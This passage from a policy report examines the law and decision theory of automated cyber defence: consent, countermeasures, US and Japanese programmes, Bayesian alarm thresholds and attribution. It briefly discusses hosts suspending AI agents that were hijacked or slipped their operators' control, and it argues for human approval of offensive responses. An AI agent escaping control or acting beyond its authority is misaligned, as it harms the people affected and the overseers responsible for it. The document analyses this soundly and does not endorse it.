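A court's order generally has no force in another country, where a state needs the other government's consent. US Cyber Command, for example, has sent teams to look for intruders on networks in Ukraine, Lithuania and Albania at those governments' invitation. The main statement of the rules is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat much of their content as binding custom. Under them, a state's consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful only if the consent is valid and the act stays within the limits of that consent. An invitation to search a ministry's network for malware therefore does not cover following the intruder into a telecoms company's network. A hosting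 company's permission may settle whether the access is a criminal break-in, but it does not replace its government's consent, and that government can still object to a foreign military operating on its territory.

### The innocent relay

Entering a system abroad without consent carries a legal risk, but the first risk is practical, because the machine sending the attack often belongs to another victim. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that 99.4 per cent of the attack packets Japanese agencies recorded came from overseas addresses, but an address identifies only the last machine in the chain. *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes defenders struggling with compromised computers that attackers can use against targets in other countries.

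The best-known proposal for an automatic counterattack drew this objection as soon as it became public. In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked US National Security Agency documents, described a programme in development called MonsterMind. It would search internet traffic for the patterns of a foreign cyberattack, block the attack on entry, and strike back with no human involved. Snowden objected that attackers disguise their origin, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. He also objected that the system would have to examine nearly all private communications entering the country.

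The agency did not confirm the programme, and no public document shows that anyone built the counterattack function, so MonsterMind is weak evidence about what the United States has deployed. The objection holds whether or not the programme existed, because a system can correctly identify the attacking machine and still be wrong about whose it is.

Human planners can misjudge the reach of a disruption too. In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that the US military had dismantled an online forum, used by extremists, that Saudi Arabia and the CIA had set up to gather intelligence. A former official told the paper that the operation accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Those planners had time for debate, which an automatic counterattack would not allow.

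### Countermeasures and necessity

States disagree about when entering a foreign computer is unlawful. Britain has held since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule of sovereignty that a cyber intrusion breaks by itself, so a breach requires something more, such as coercion in another state's affairs. France holds that another state's penetration of French systems can violate its sovereignty. Kurosaki (2023), in *The International Legal Framework for Japan’s Active Cyber Defense*, concludes that because it is hard to predict when an operation will break a rule, and other countries' views affect the answer, Japan needs grounds that would excuse the operation if it did. Apart from consent, the two main grounds are countermeasures and necessity.

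A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach a state's obligations to another state, but which the law permits as an answer to the other state's own breach. The International Law Commission's articles attach several conditions:

- The target must be a state that has committed an unlawful act. A criminal gang acting for itself doesn't qualify, although its host state may have breached a duty of its own by knowingly letting it operate.
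- The aim must be to make that state stop or repair the damage. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The victim must first call on the other state to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement when it has to act urgently to protect its rights, and Britain holds that it need not always warn before answering a covert intrusion.
- The response must be in proportion to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
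- It has to end once the other state complies.

A state that takes countermeasures based on mistaken facts is responsible for its own breach, even if it acted in good faith. Governments disagree about whether an ally may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. In 2019, Estonia argued that this is allowed, and France argued that it is not.

These conditions are hard for an automated system to meet. Software can test whether a measure is reversible, but attributing an attack to a state usually takes investigators weeks or longer. Relayed attacks add another difficulty. If one state attacks through a clinic's hijacked server in a second state, the victim's response can be excused as a countermeasure where it breaches obligations to the attacker, but not where it breaches obligations to the clinic's country, which may have done nothing wrong.

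Necessity avoids the attribution problem, because it requires no wrongdoing by anyone. A state may plead necessity if an act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and the act does not seriously damage an essential interest of the affected states or of the international community as a whole. A state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, and even a valid plea may leave it owing compensation. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that customary law allows the plea, but only in exceptional cases. It rejected Hungary's plea because the feared environmental damage was too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to respond.

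The words "only way" give the ladder some legal force. If the power company can stop the attack by blocking the clinic's server at its own firewall, its government can't claim that disabling the server was the only way to stop it. The plea is stronger if the server is about to send an erase command to forty plants, several of them have old equipment that can't block it, and the hosting company isn't answering the phone. An automated system that reports which lower steps it tried, and what happened, would therefore give government lawyers evidence they need.

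Neither ground normally permits force, though whether necessity could ever excuse a small amount of it remains unsettled.

### Written approval in the United States

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum issued in August, creates a programme that lets vetted American companies, under government control, spy on foreign criminal groups online and disrupt their systems. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.

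The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to reach the level of a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text doesn't name anyone who may approve such an operation instead. This rule sorts operations by their effects, as the ladder does, but it also requires the directors to apply one of the most disputed thresholds in the Charter. Under the traditional American emphasis on physical damage, they might be able to approve an operation that paralysed a foreign banking system without breaking anything, but Norway or France might call the same operation a use of force.

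The memorandum also has a rule for when officials are unsure who the target is. The programme covers foreign groups that neither belong to a foreign government nor operate "wholly" under one's direction. Officials must assume that a group meets this description unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) explains that criminal groups are hard to separate from governments because governments fund, direct or coerce some of them, and some state hackers steal for themselves in their spare time. Telling them apart could take months of intelligence work, and the chance to act may be gone by then.

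The presumption removes much of that delay by favouring action when there is doubt. CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding operations against state-associated groups, but the wording is less strict. A gang that takes some orders from a security service and also robs banks on its own account is not "wholly" under state direction, so it remains a permitted target. The presumption also binds only American officials. If the gang turns out to be a front for a military unit, that unit's government will see an American attack on its forces. Under the law of state responsibility, the company's work will count as an act of the United States because the company acted on American instructions.

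This is a reasonable default for dealing with a ring of romance scammers. The opposite default would be safer for a group that breaks into power stations, because state involvement is much more likely and misjudging it is more dangerous. CSIS recommends a list of permitted targets, backed by shared intelligence, which would at least mean that attribution is done before the operation.

A company that finds it has exceeded its approval must stop, limit the use of any data it should not have collected, and notify the government at once. It must also report if it comes to believe that an approved operation may kill someone or amount to force. The listed examples of exceeding approval concern Americans and computers in the United States, so a hijacked server in Germany would trigger the duty to stop and notify only if the written approval had excluded it. Each company may have to post a bond of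 at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

Under these rules a company couldn't set up its own MonsterMind, because two officials have to approve each operation first. The memorandum requires the programme to automate its procedures where appropriate, but drafting a proposal faster doesn't remove the need for approval. Approval also slows the response, so an attack that finishes in four minutes will be over before anyone has read the proposal. A defender has to withstand it using measures on its own network.

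### Neutralisation in peacetime in Japan

Japan has given similar powers to its police and armed forces, with more room to act urgently. In May 2025, parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence, and the power to enter and disable attacking servers took effect on 1 October 2026. Until then, Japan had mostly responded after discovering damage, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026).

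Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) describes the procedure in the Japanese bill as it then stood. Specially designated police officers may enter a system and neutralise the threat when they detect a suspected attack and must act immediately to prevent serious harm. They need prior approval from an independent commission, except in emergencies, when they may notify it afterwards. If the system is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. The prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, against a sophisticated foreign attack on the government or critical infrastructure, again with the commission's approval or later notification.

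None of these steps requires a finding that Japan has suffered an armed attack or is in an armed conflict. The test is the expected harm and the urgency, which police officers can assess much more easily than the legal status of a confrontation with another state.

It is less certain whether other states will accept this. Japan Press Weekly, which carries the Japanese Communist Party's news in English, objects that disabling a server abroad could be a pre-emptive act of war that the UN Charter prohibits. This objection is too strong for most operations, because switching off a rented server breaks nothing and would not count as force under most governments' criteria. It is fairer when a hospital or power grid depends on the disabled machine. A senior Japanese official weakened the government's case by telling TV Asahi that the power was comparable, in the cyber world, to the ability to strike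 enemy bases. Foreign governments are likely to remember that comparison when they find that Japanese police have accessed a server on their territory.

Recorded Future notes that the government's new power to collect and analyse communications data will not take effect until November 2027. For more than a year, officials can disable foreign servers but will lack one of the main tools the laws provide for identifying them, so they must rely on victims' reports, security companies and allies. They may also be under pressure to start disabling servers soon. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, reports that in late October the government said it wanted to disable attacking computers in response to a rise in attacks.

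An agent acting for the police would make the emergency exception especially hard to limit. Officers can treat an emergency as unusual because they normally have time to ask the commission for approval. A system that reacts in milliseconds would classify nearly every attack as too urgent to wait, so prior approval would become rare. The exception is safer if a named officer has to invoke it each time.

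### Baldoni's line at the edge of the network

Roberto Baldoni, who used to head Italy's national cybersecurity agency, suggests sorting responses by who controls the system they affect. In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), he proposes that governments decide in advance when a company hosting a harmful AI agent may intervene without asking. The company could revoke the agent's access, isolate its resources, suspend it or put it in a safe mode. These measures are narrow and reversible, and they affect systems the company already controls. Anything further would be up to public authorities.

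The same division would apply to defensive agents. They could block connections, cancel passwords, isolate machines and redirect traffic almost instantly, within categories the government had approved. They would need government authorisation to enter an adversary's or a third country's systems.

The proposal is attractive because it makes attribution unnecessary when it is hardest. Baldoni points out that investigators may have to work out whether someone ordered an AI agent to cause harm, hijacked it, or lost control of it. A hosting company can suspend the agent in all three cases and let the investigators find out later. The proposal also applies equally in peace and war, so a mistaken belief that a conflict has begun would not by itself widen the company's permissions.

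Its weakness is that other people may depend on a system the operator controls. A large cloud provider runs hospital records, airline bookings and some government systems. It can easily restore a suspended account, but a patient whose records were unavailable during surgery may not recover. If the government approves "isolating resources" as a category, it needs to specify how many customers the isolation may affect and for how long.

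### How safe it is to defend one's own network

The British government's specialists doubt that defenders can hand much of this work to AI agents yet. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a post by Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Chismon's argument, summarised in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), starts with a difference in feedback between attackers and defenders. An attacker's software can detect when it has succeeded, because the break-in works or the malware contacts its owner. A defender often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an intruder who hasn't acted yet.

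Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defender works on live systems, where a faulty patch can take down remote access for the whole staff and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon suggests that some board members would see such a disruption as much like a successful attack, except that they would have someone to blame. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do.

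The CrowdStrike outage shows how much harm a defensive change can do. On 19 July 2024 the American security company sent a routine update to its software on customers' Windows computers, to help it recognise a new kind of attack. The update made the software look for a twenty-first piece of data when it had received only twenty, so it tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

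CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The change was reversible by the usual definition, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. No AI agent made the decision and no attacker was involved. The fault relevant to automated defence is that CrowdStrike sent the update to customers everywhere at once, so the first computers to crash couldn't serve as a warning for the rest. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

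Still, requiring a person to weigh each defensive action would be too strict if it covered everything that defenders already automate. Security software at the large Polish plant blocked the disk-erasing program automatically, and the plant could have lost its computers if the software had been required to wait for an engineer. Blocking one suspicious program on one machine is well tested and has a small effect if it is wrong. Chismon's post also contains a more useful test than the general rule, in which defenders judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The Polish block does well on that test, while the CrowdStrike update does badly on reach and criticality, and on reversibility once the computers had crashed.

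The same centre, the NCSC, plans to automate far more. Its Cyber Shield would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and "blue" agents to defend them against attacks in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the organisations that own the systems would control the agents. Some of the planned functions, such as scanning British networks for weaknesses, already exist in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, spoke of having the system running within five years. The NCSC's later outline gave no date.

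Two practitioners quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) doubt that organisations are ready for Cyber Shield. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio says old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, a firm that tests clients' defences, finds weak passwords and badly configured systems more often than the sophisticated attacks that the shield is supposed to stop. Both work for companies that sell security services, but the Polish campaign partly supports their view, since its attackers could prepare for months with stolen accounts.

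These objections are about whether Cyber Shield will work, but CrowdStrike suggests a different worry, which grows if the system works well. The plan includes agents that learn about threats from one another, and automatic blocking of malicious websites across the whole country. If one company's agent wrongly blocks an address, that company loses a connection. If every agent in the country adopts the block within a minute, and the address belongs to a payment processor, shops may be unable to take cards. Blocking traffic is near the bottom of the ladder, but at this scale it would be as serious as some responses near the top.

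So a designer has to limit both which responses the system may use and how far each one can spread. The power company's agent could block an address on its own network for an hour, and the block would then lapse unless an engineer renewed it. Other companies could receive the address as a warning, test the block on a few machines and watch what stopped working before applying it everywhere.

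## Weighing the evidence and setting the level needed to act

An alarm at the power company is evidence of an attack, but an attack may still be unlikely. The probability depends on how common such attacks are and how often the alarm sounds without one. A designer has to estimate this probability, then decide how high it must be before the system takes each response on the ladder. The calculation is short, but reliable numbers for it are hard to find.

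### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

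Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack opening hostilities today is 1 in 1,000. An alarm catches 90 per cent of such attacks and sounds falsely on 1 per cent of other days, so its likelihood ratio is 90. If it sounds, the odds of an attack rise from 1:999 to 90:999, a probability of about 8 per cent.

Counting days gives the same answer. Over 100,000 days, attacks begin on 100, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 other days, so only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real. A starting chance of 1 in 1,000 per day means an attack about every three years, which is far more often than most countries are attacked. In practice, an even smaller share of the alarms from a system this accurate would usually be real.

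Many people expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the point to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of industrial plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false.

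### Second alarms and large numbers of monitors

If a second, independent alarm of the same quality also sounds, the odds rise by another factor of 90, to 8,100 to 999, which is a probability of about 89 per cent. "Independent" means that once it is known whether there is an attack, the first alarm does not help predict whether the second will sound.

Few pairs of alarms are independent. Suppose the second monitor reads the same radar feed as the first. It sounds in 90 per cent of real attacks, but also in 45 per cent of cases where the first alarm is false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore only 2, and it raises the probability of an attack from 8 to about 15 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if the alarms were independent. A duty officer sees two alarms in both cases, and can't tell which probability applies without knowing where each monitor gets its data.

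Events reported by separate sensors can also share a cause. On the Baltic night, a winter storm could have dragged a ship's anchor across the cable and blown a drone off course. The monitoring agent would need to consider the storm before it counted those two events as independent signs of an attack.

Adding monitors also makes false alarms more frequent. If 100 independent monitors each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance of no false alarms that day is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. There is therefore at least one false alarm on about 63 per cent of days, two or more on about 26 per cent, and three or more on about 8 per cent.

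So the figure of 89 per cent applies to two monitors chosen in advance, not to any two out of a hundred, because among a hundred monitors a pair of false alarms turns up about once every four days. An official who notices malware, a broken cable and a drone in one night should ask how many other things the office was watching, and how often three of them go wrong on the same night in an ordinary winter. To cut the chance of any false alarm to 1 per cent a day, each of the 100 monitors would need a daily false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, and monitors that strict would usually miss more attacks.

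### How probable an attack has to be

An 8 per cent chance of attack may be enough to justify one response but far too low for another, depending on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Let *F* be the net loss from acting when there is no attack, compared with holding back, and let *M* be the net loss from holding back during a real attack, compared with acting.

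If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it holds back, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when the second figure is larger, which happens when:

*p > F / (F + M)*

Suppose that needlessly isolating a segment of the power company's network does 1 unit of harm, and failing to isolate it during a real attack does 50. The probability of attack needed to justify isolating it is then 1/51, or about 2 per cent. One alarm is enough, even though it is probably false. A lecture in LMU's *Advanced Machine Learning* makes the general point that it can be better to choose the less probable possibility.

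Now suppose the response is to disrupt a server abroad. Disrupting it by mistake does 500 units of harm, because the server may belong to a hospital or the host government may retaliate. Failing to disrupt it during a real attack again does 50 units of harm. The level needed to act is 500/550, or about 91 per cent, so even two independent alarms, which give a probability of 89 per cent, are not enough.

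Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so officials don't need to put a money value on a blackout or a diplomatic crisis. They need to say how many missed attacks would be as bad as one wrongful disruption, which is ten in this example. The ratio can change with the season. If the isolated segment controls a heating plant in January, *F* might be 10 instead of 1, and the level needed would rise to about 17 per cent. One alarm would then no longer be enough, even with a second that mostly repeated it.

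A small chance of catastrophe can make up most of *F*. If a wrongful disruption has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that would do 100,000 units of damage, *F* rises by 1,000 and the level needed rises from 91 to about 97 per cent. A successful step low on the ladder also makes the higher steps harder to justify, because it shrinks *M* during the incident. Once the power company has isolated the affected machines, for example, disrupting the foreign server may prevent only 5 units of damage instead of 50, which raises the level needed from 91 to 99 per cent.

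The rule also assumes that acting against a real attack helps. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a basic condition for a reasonable set of costs, which is that a mistake must cost more than the correct choice. A counterattack fails this condition if it would provoke the attacker into doing something worse. *M* is then zero or negative, and no probability of a real attack is high enough to justify counterattacking.

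Finally, *p* has to be the probability of whatever the response is meant to stop. For isolating a segment, *p* is the probability that a destructive program is spreading there, whoever wrote it. Disrupting a server abroad makes sense only if the attack is real, that server is controlling it, and switching the server off would stop it. If each of these is 95 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is about 86 per cent, which is below the required 91 per cent.

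### Waiting for more evidence

If two alarms fall just short of the level needed, the system can wait for a third piece of evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test, for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations, accepts the claim if the product reaches an upper limit, rejects it if the product falls to a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. The limits depend on how often the observer can tolerate wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the claim.

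Suppose the monitoring agent starts with a probability of 8 per cent after one alarm and makes an independent check every hour. A suspicious result triples the odds and a clean one cuts them to a third. Five suspicious results in a row raise the probability to about 96 per cent, enough for the disruption abroad. Four clean results from the same starting point lower it to roughly 1 in 900. If the results are mixed, the agent keeps checking.

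Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain that the proof fails when observations depend on one another. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the test is still close to the best possible when the tolerated error rates are very small, as long as the average evidence per observation approaches a stable value quickly enough. That assumption may be fair for a faulty machine but is doubtful for an attacker who changes methods partway through an attack.

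Wald's test also assumes the claim is either true or false from the start. A monitor that runs all year, however, has to detect a change in a quiet network that could come at any time. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. The most widely known method, CUSUM, keeps a running score. Each observation raises the score if it looks more like an attack and lowers it if it looks more like normal operation. The score never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't lower it far enough to hide a later attack. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a set level.

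Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated data. After 500 observations, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its usual spread, which is too small a change to see on a graph. With the alarm level set at 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A level of 1 would make it react sooner, but would also cause a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay lasts one second if the sensor reports 60 times a second, and about two months if it reports once a day.

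Reducing false alarms delays detection more when the attack is harder to see. By the standard approximation for CUSUM, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 460 observations to the average delay in detecting that small change, but only about five if the change is ten times larger. A designer can therefore set a strict alarm level for erased disks, which are conspicuous, with little added delay. An equally strict level for the quiet theft of accounts could delay the alarm until the thieves had finished.

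CUSUM needs a description of what the data will look like during an attack, but not an estimate of how often attacks begin. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) also describes Albert Shiryaev's method, which starts from a probability for when the change will come and sounds the alarm once the probability that it has happened reaches a set level. In the paper's run with a similar small change and an alarm level of 80 per cent, detection took about 500 observations.

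#### When waiting costs more than it teaches

Even a perfect investigation can take too long. After one alarm, when the probability of a real attack is 8 per cent, isolating the network segment at once has an expected loss of about 0.9 units, all from the chance that the isolation is needless. Suppose an engineer could establish within ten minutes whether the attack is real. Waiting would save those 0.9 units but would let a real attack continue in the meantime. With *M* at 50, waiting is better only if a real attack would do less than about 22 per cent of its damage in those ten minutes. A disk-erasing program could easily do more, so the agent should isolate the segment before the engineer investigates.

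The result is the opposite for the foreign server. At 89 per cent, disrupting it immediately has an expected loss of about 55 units, while waiting has an expected loss of at most about 45, even if the attack finishes before any new evidence arrives. The defender should wait, and use the time to block and isolate.

Deeks and colleagues reach a similar position without the arithmetic. They suggest that an automated cyber response should alert a human and have the smallest effect that will halt the attack until that person can evaluate the situation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for ordinary company networks, as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

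Acting can also destroy evidence. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, operators at the smaller Polish plant reset the controllers the attackers had locked and reloaded the controllers' programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, which the manufacturer could not recover. An automated system that restores machines within seconds should copy their logs first whenever it can.

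### How investigators weigh evidence about the attacker

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, investigators try to identify an attacker from its methods, its malware, the servers and routers it used, and its likely reasons for choosing the target. By Bayes' rule, a clue is strong evidence if it would be much more likely with one suspect than with any other. Features that many groups share, or that an attacker could have planted, are weak evidence.

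In the Polish case, specialists weighed the clues differently. CERT Polska relied mainly on infrastructure. The traffic between the hijacked devices largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for Static Tundra, a group linked to the FSB, although no one had publicly tied that group to a destructive attack before. One disk-erasing program behaved somewhat like earlier tools of another group, Sandworm, but CERT Polska found the similarity too slight for an attribution. An AI language model had probably written most of a second erasing program, which had no distinctive features that could help identify anyone.

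ESET (2026) focused on the malware and its methods, found a strong overlap with Sandworm's earlier attacks, and attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence. Sandworm is thought to belong to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm*. The two findings therefore point to different Russian agencies.

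How much this disagreement matters depends on the response. Suppose an analyst gives Static Tundra a 50 per cent chance, Sandworm 40 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. If both groups work for Russian agencies, there is a 90 per cent chance that a Russian agency was behind the attack, which may be enough for a diplomatic protest. An operation to disable one group's servers would have at best an even chance of hitting the right group.

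Even after the hackers are identified, showing that a state is legally responsible for them takes evidence of their link to it. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (GCSP, 2025) sets out rules covering hackers who are part of the state, who exercise governmental authority, or who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Each of these links needs its own evidence.

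#### Confidence and proof

Confidence ratings such as ESET's "medium confidence" reflect the quality of the sources and reasoning, and are not probabilities. The US intelligence standard, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* describes it, uses one scale for likelihood, with terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly", and another for the analysts' confidence, from low to high. Analysts must not put both in one sentence, to avoid confusion. Sophos' *Confidence Assessment* warns that even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong. If a program turned "medium confidence" into 60 per cent and used it in Bayes' rule, the figure would have no basis.

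Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that when the states it studied publicly blamed someone for a cyber operation, they stated a likelihood or level of confidence in only a few cases and mentioned technical evidence only occasionally.

Legal standards of proof don't provide a percentage either. Davis, in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, argues that the law on countermeasures in effect requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it excuses no mistake about who was responsible. He contrasts this with self-defence, where the consequences may be graver because a state may use military force. *The Law of Attribution* argues more generally that the law requires sufficient certainty, not a guarantee, and that lawyers can decide how much is sufficient. Neither standard can be derived from the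 cost rule. The 91 per cent in the example comes from two assumed costs, so a court would have no reason to accept it as proof.

Attribution is also slow. Deeks and colleagues note that when a South Korean warship sank, the government needed weeks to conclude that North Korea was responsible. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could make confident attribution impossible by producing weapons that are hard to trace and spreading disinformation about who used them. The AI-written program in Poland is a mild example, although investigators there could still work from the infrastructure. A system that must respond in seconds therefore has to rely on evidence about what is happening to its own machines.

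### Where the numbers fail

The starting probability, or prior, influences the result more than most users would expect. In the table, the alarms are the same as before and only the prior changes.

| Chance of an attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second that mostly repeats the first | After a second, independent alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 65% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 15% | 89% |
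| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 45% |

Two independent alarms justify disrupting the foreign server in the top row but not in the other two. Nobody can say with much authority which row applies to a given country on a given day. As Deeks and colleagues point out, states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since the UN Charter came into force, and the circumstances vary so much that comparisons may be useless. An official who wants the system to strike can choose a prior that produces that result, and nobody could prove the choice wrong.

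A prior should still change when there is good reason. The smaller Polish plant was undergoing maintenance when its turbine stopped, so the company assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere and treated the stoppage as a possible attack. Both had the same evidence from the plant, but CERT Polska had a better prior. A power company's agent could start from a higher probability of attack after a warning about attacks on other plants. It must not then count that warning again as new evidence. Two agencies can make the same error without noticing if they keep raising their alert levels in response to each other.

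The alarm's reliability is uncertain too. Engineers can measure its false-alarm rate by running it for a few quiet years, but they can't measure what share of war-opening attacks it catches until several have happened. The 90 per cent detection rate therefore has to come from exercises and simulations, in which the attackers behave as the designers imagined.

Deception makes the likelihood ratio unreliable. The false-alarm rate is estimated from days when nobody was trying to set off the alarm. If an opponent can easily imitate an attack, the signal will appear more often when there is no real attack, and its likelihood ratio may fall from 90 to nearly 1. Collecting more data from quiet years would not reveal this change.

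Deciding how bad each kind of error would be is a political judgment. A government close to a hostile neighbour may fear a miss more than a distant ally does, and two governments may disagree about how much harm to foreign civilians should count. Deeks and colleagues expect a state reluctant to use force to build a different self-defence algorithm from a more willing one. An engineer who sets *F* = 500 is making such a judgment and should have an official's signed approval for it.

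### Fixed rules or live calculation

These problems are an argument for leaving probabilities out of the system altogether. A fixed rule, such as "isolate the segment if the disk-erasing program appears on two machines", is easy to test, and lawyers and engineers can read it in advance. Deeks and colleagues think that people can probably predict every step a system will take only if it follows pre-programmed logic. They also warn that if a machine reports only that an attack is 90 per cent likely, people may act on the figure without knowing where it came from. A fixed rule also has no prior that someone could adjust during a crisis to make the system act more readily.

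A fixed rule also depends on probabilities and on the harm each kind of error would do, which the people who wrote it may never have examined. Isolating a segment after one alarm makes sense only if the chance of an attack at that point is higher than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who never did the calculation might assume that the alarm was nearly always right. Fixed rules can also become wrong when circumstances change. The rule "Treat a fault during maintenance as a contractor's error" would have been wrong at the Polish plant that day, though it would have worked there on almost any other.

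The reply is right about where rules come from, but the system doesn't have to recalculate everything during an attack, because designers can do the calculation beforehand over a range of priors and see which decisions stay the same. In the table, two independent alarms justify isolating the segment in every row, since even the lowest probability, 45 per cent, is far above the 2 per cent needed, so that can be a fixed rule. One alarm is enough in the top two rows but not in the bottom one, so the rule for a single alarm could depend on the posture an official has declared. Whether two alarms justify disrupting the foreign server depends entirely on the prior, so that decision is a poor candidate for automation.

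If the system reports a probability, it should also give the reasons. A duty officer can do more with "two alarms, both from the northern radar, during a storm" than with "15 per cent", because the officer may know that engineers were repairing that radar.

### Why a high probability gives no permission

Suppose the evidence does reach 99 per cent, and the power company's agent has correctly traced the attack to a server in another country. The agent still has no right to enter that server, because greater certainty about the attacker doesn't extend the company's authority beyond its own network.

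States are in a similar position. Finlay and Payne (2019) explain in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state's lawful responses depend on how the law classifies the act against it. A government could be certain that a foreign agency had erased a company's disks and still have no right to respond with force, if the damage fell short of an armed attack.

The cost rule can therefore choose only among responses that the law and the system's orders already allow. The system should remove every forbidden response before it compares any probabilities. Otherwise, a very large *M* can make almost any action look justified, including one that nobody had the authority to approve.

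## Learning from past mistakes in air defence and early warning

Crews have had to judge alarms without knowing the alarms' error rates, often within minutes, and sometimes without knowing whether their country was at war. In seven well-known cases, investigators or witnesses recorded what the crew believed about the wider situation, what their equipment showed, who could have corrected them, how long they had, and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

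### Submarine B-59 in 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the US Navy did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The ships dropped practice depth charges, whose loud bang was meant as a signal. A lieutenant on one destroyer later said that his crew also dropped hand grenades packed in toilet roll tubes so that they would explode beside the hull, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

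Leys writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the submarine's crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, in temperatures of up to 45 degrees. To the crew, the explosions could have been a signal or the start of a war.

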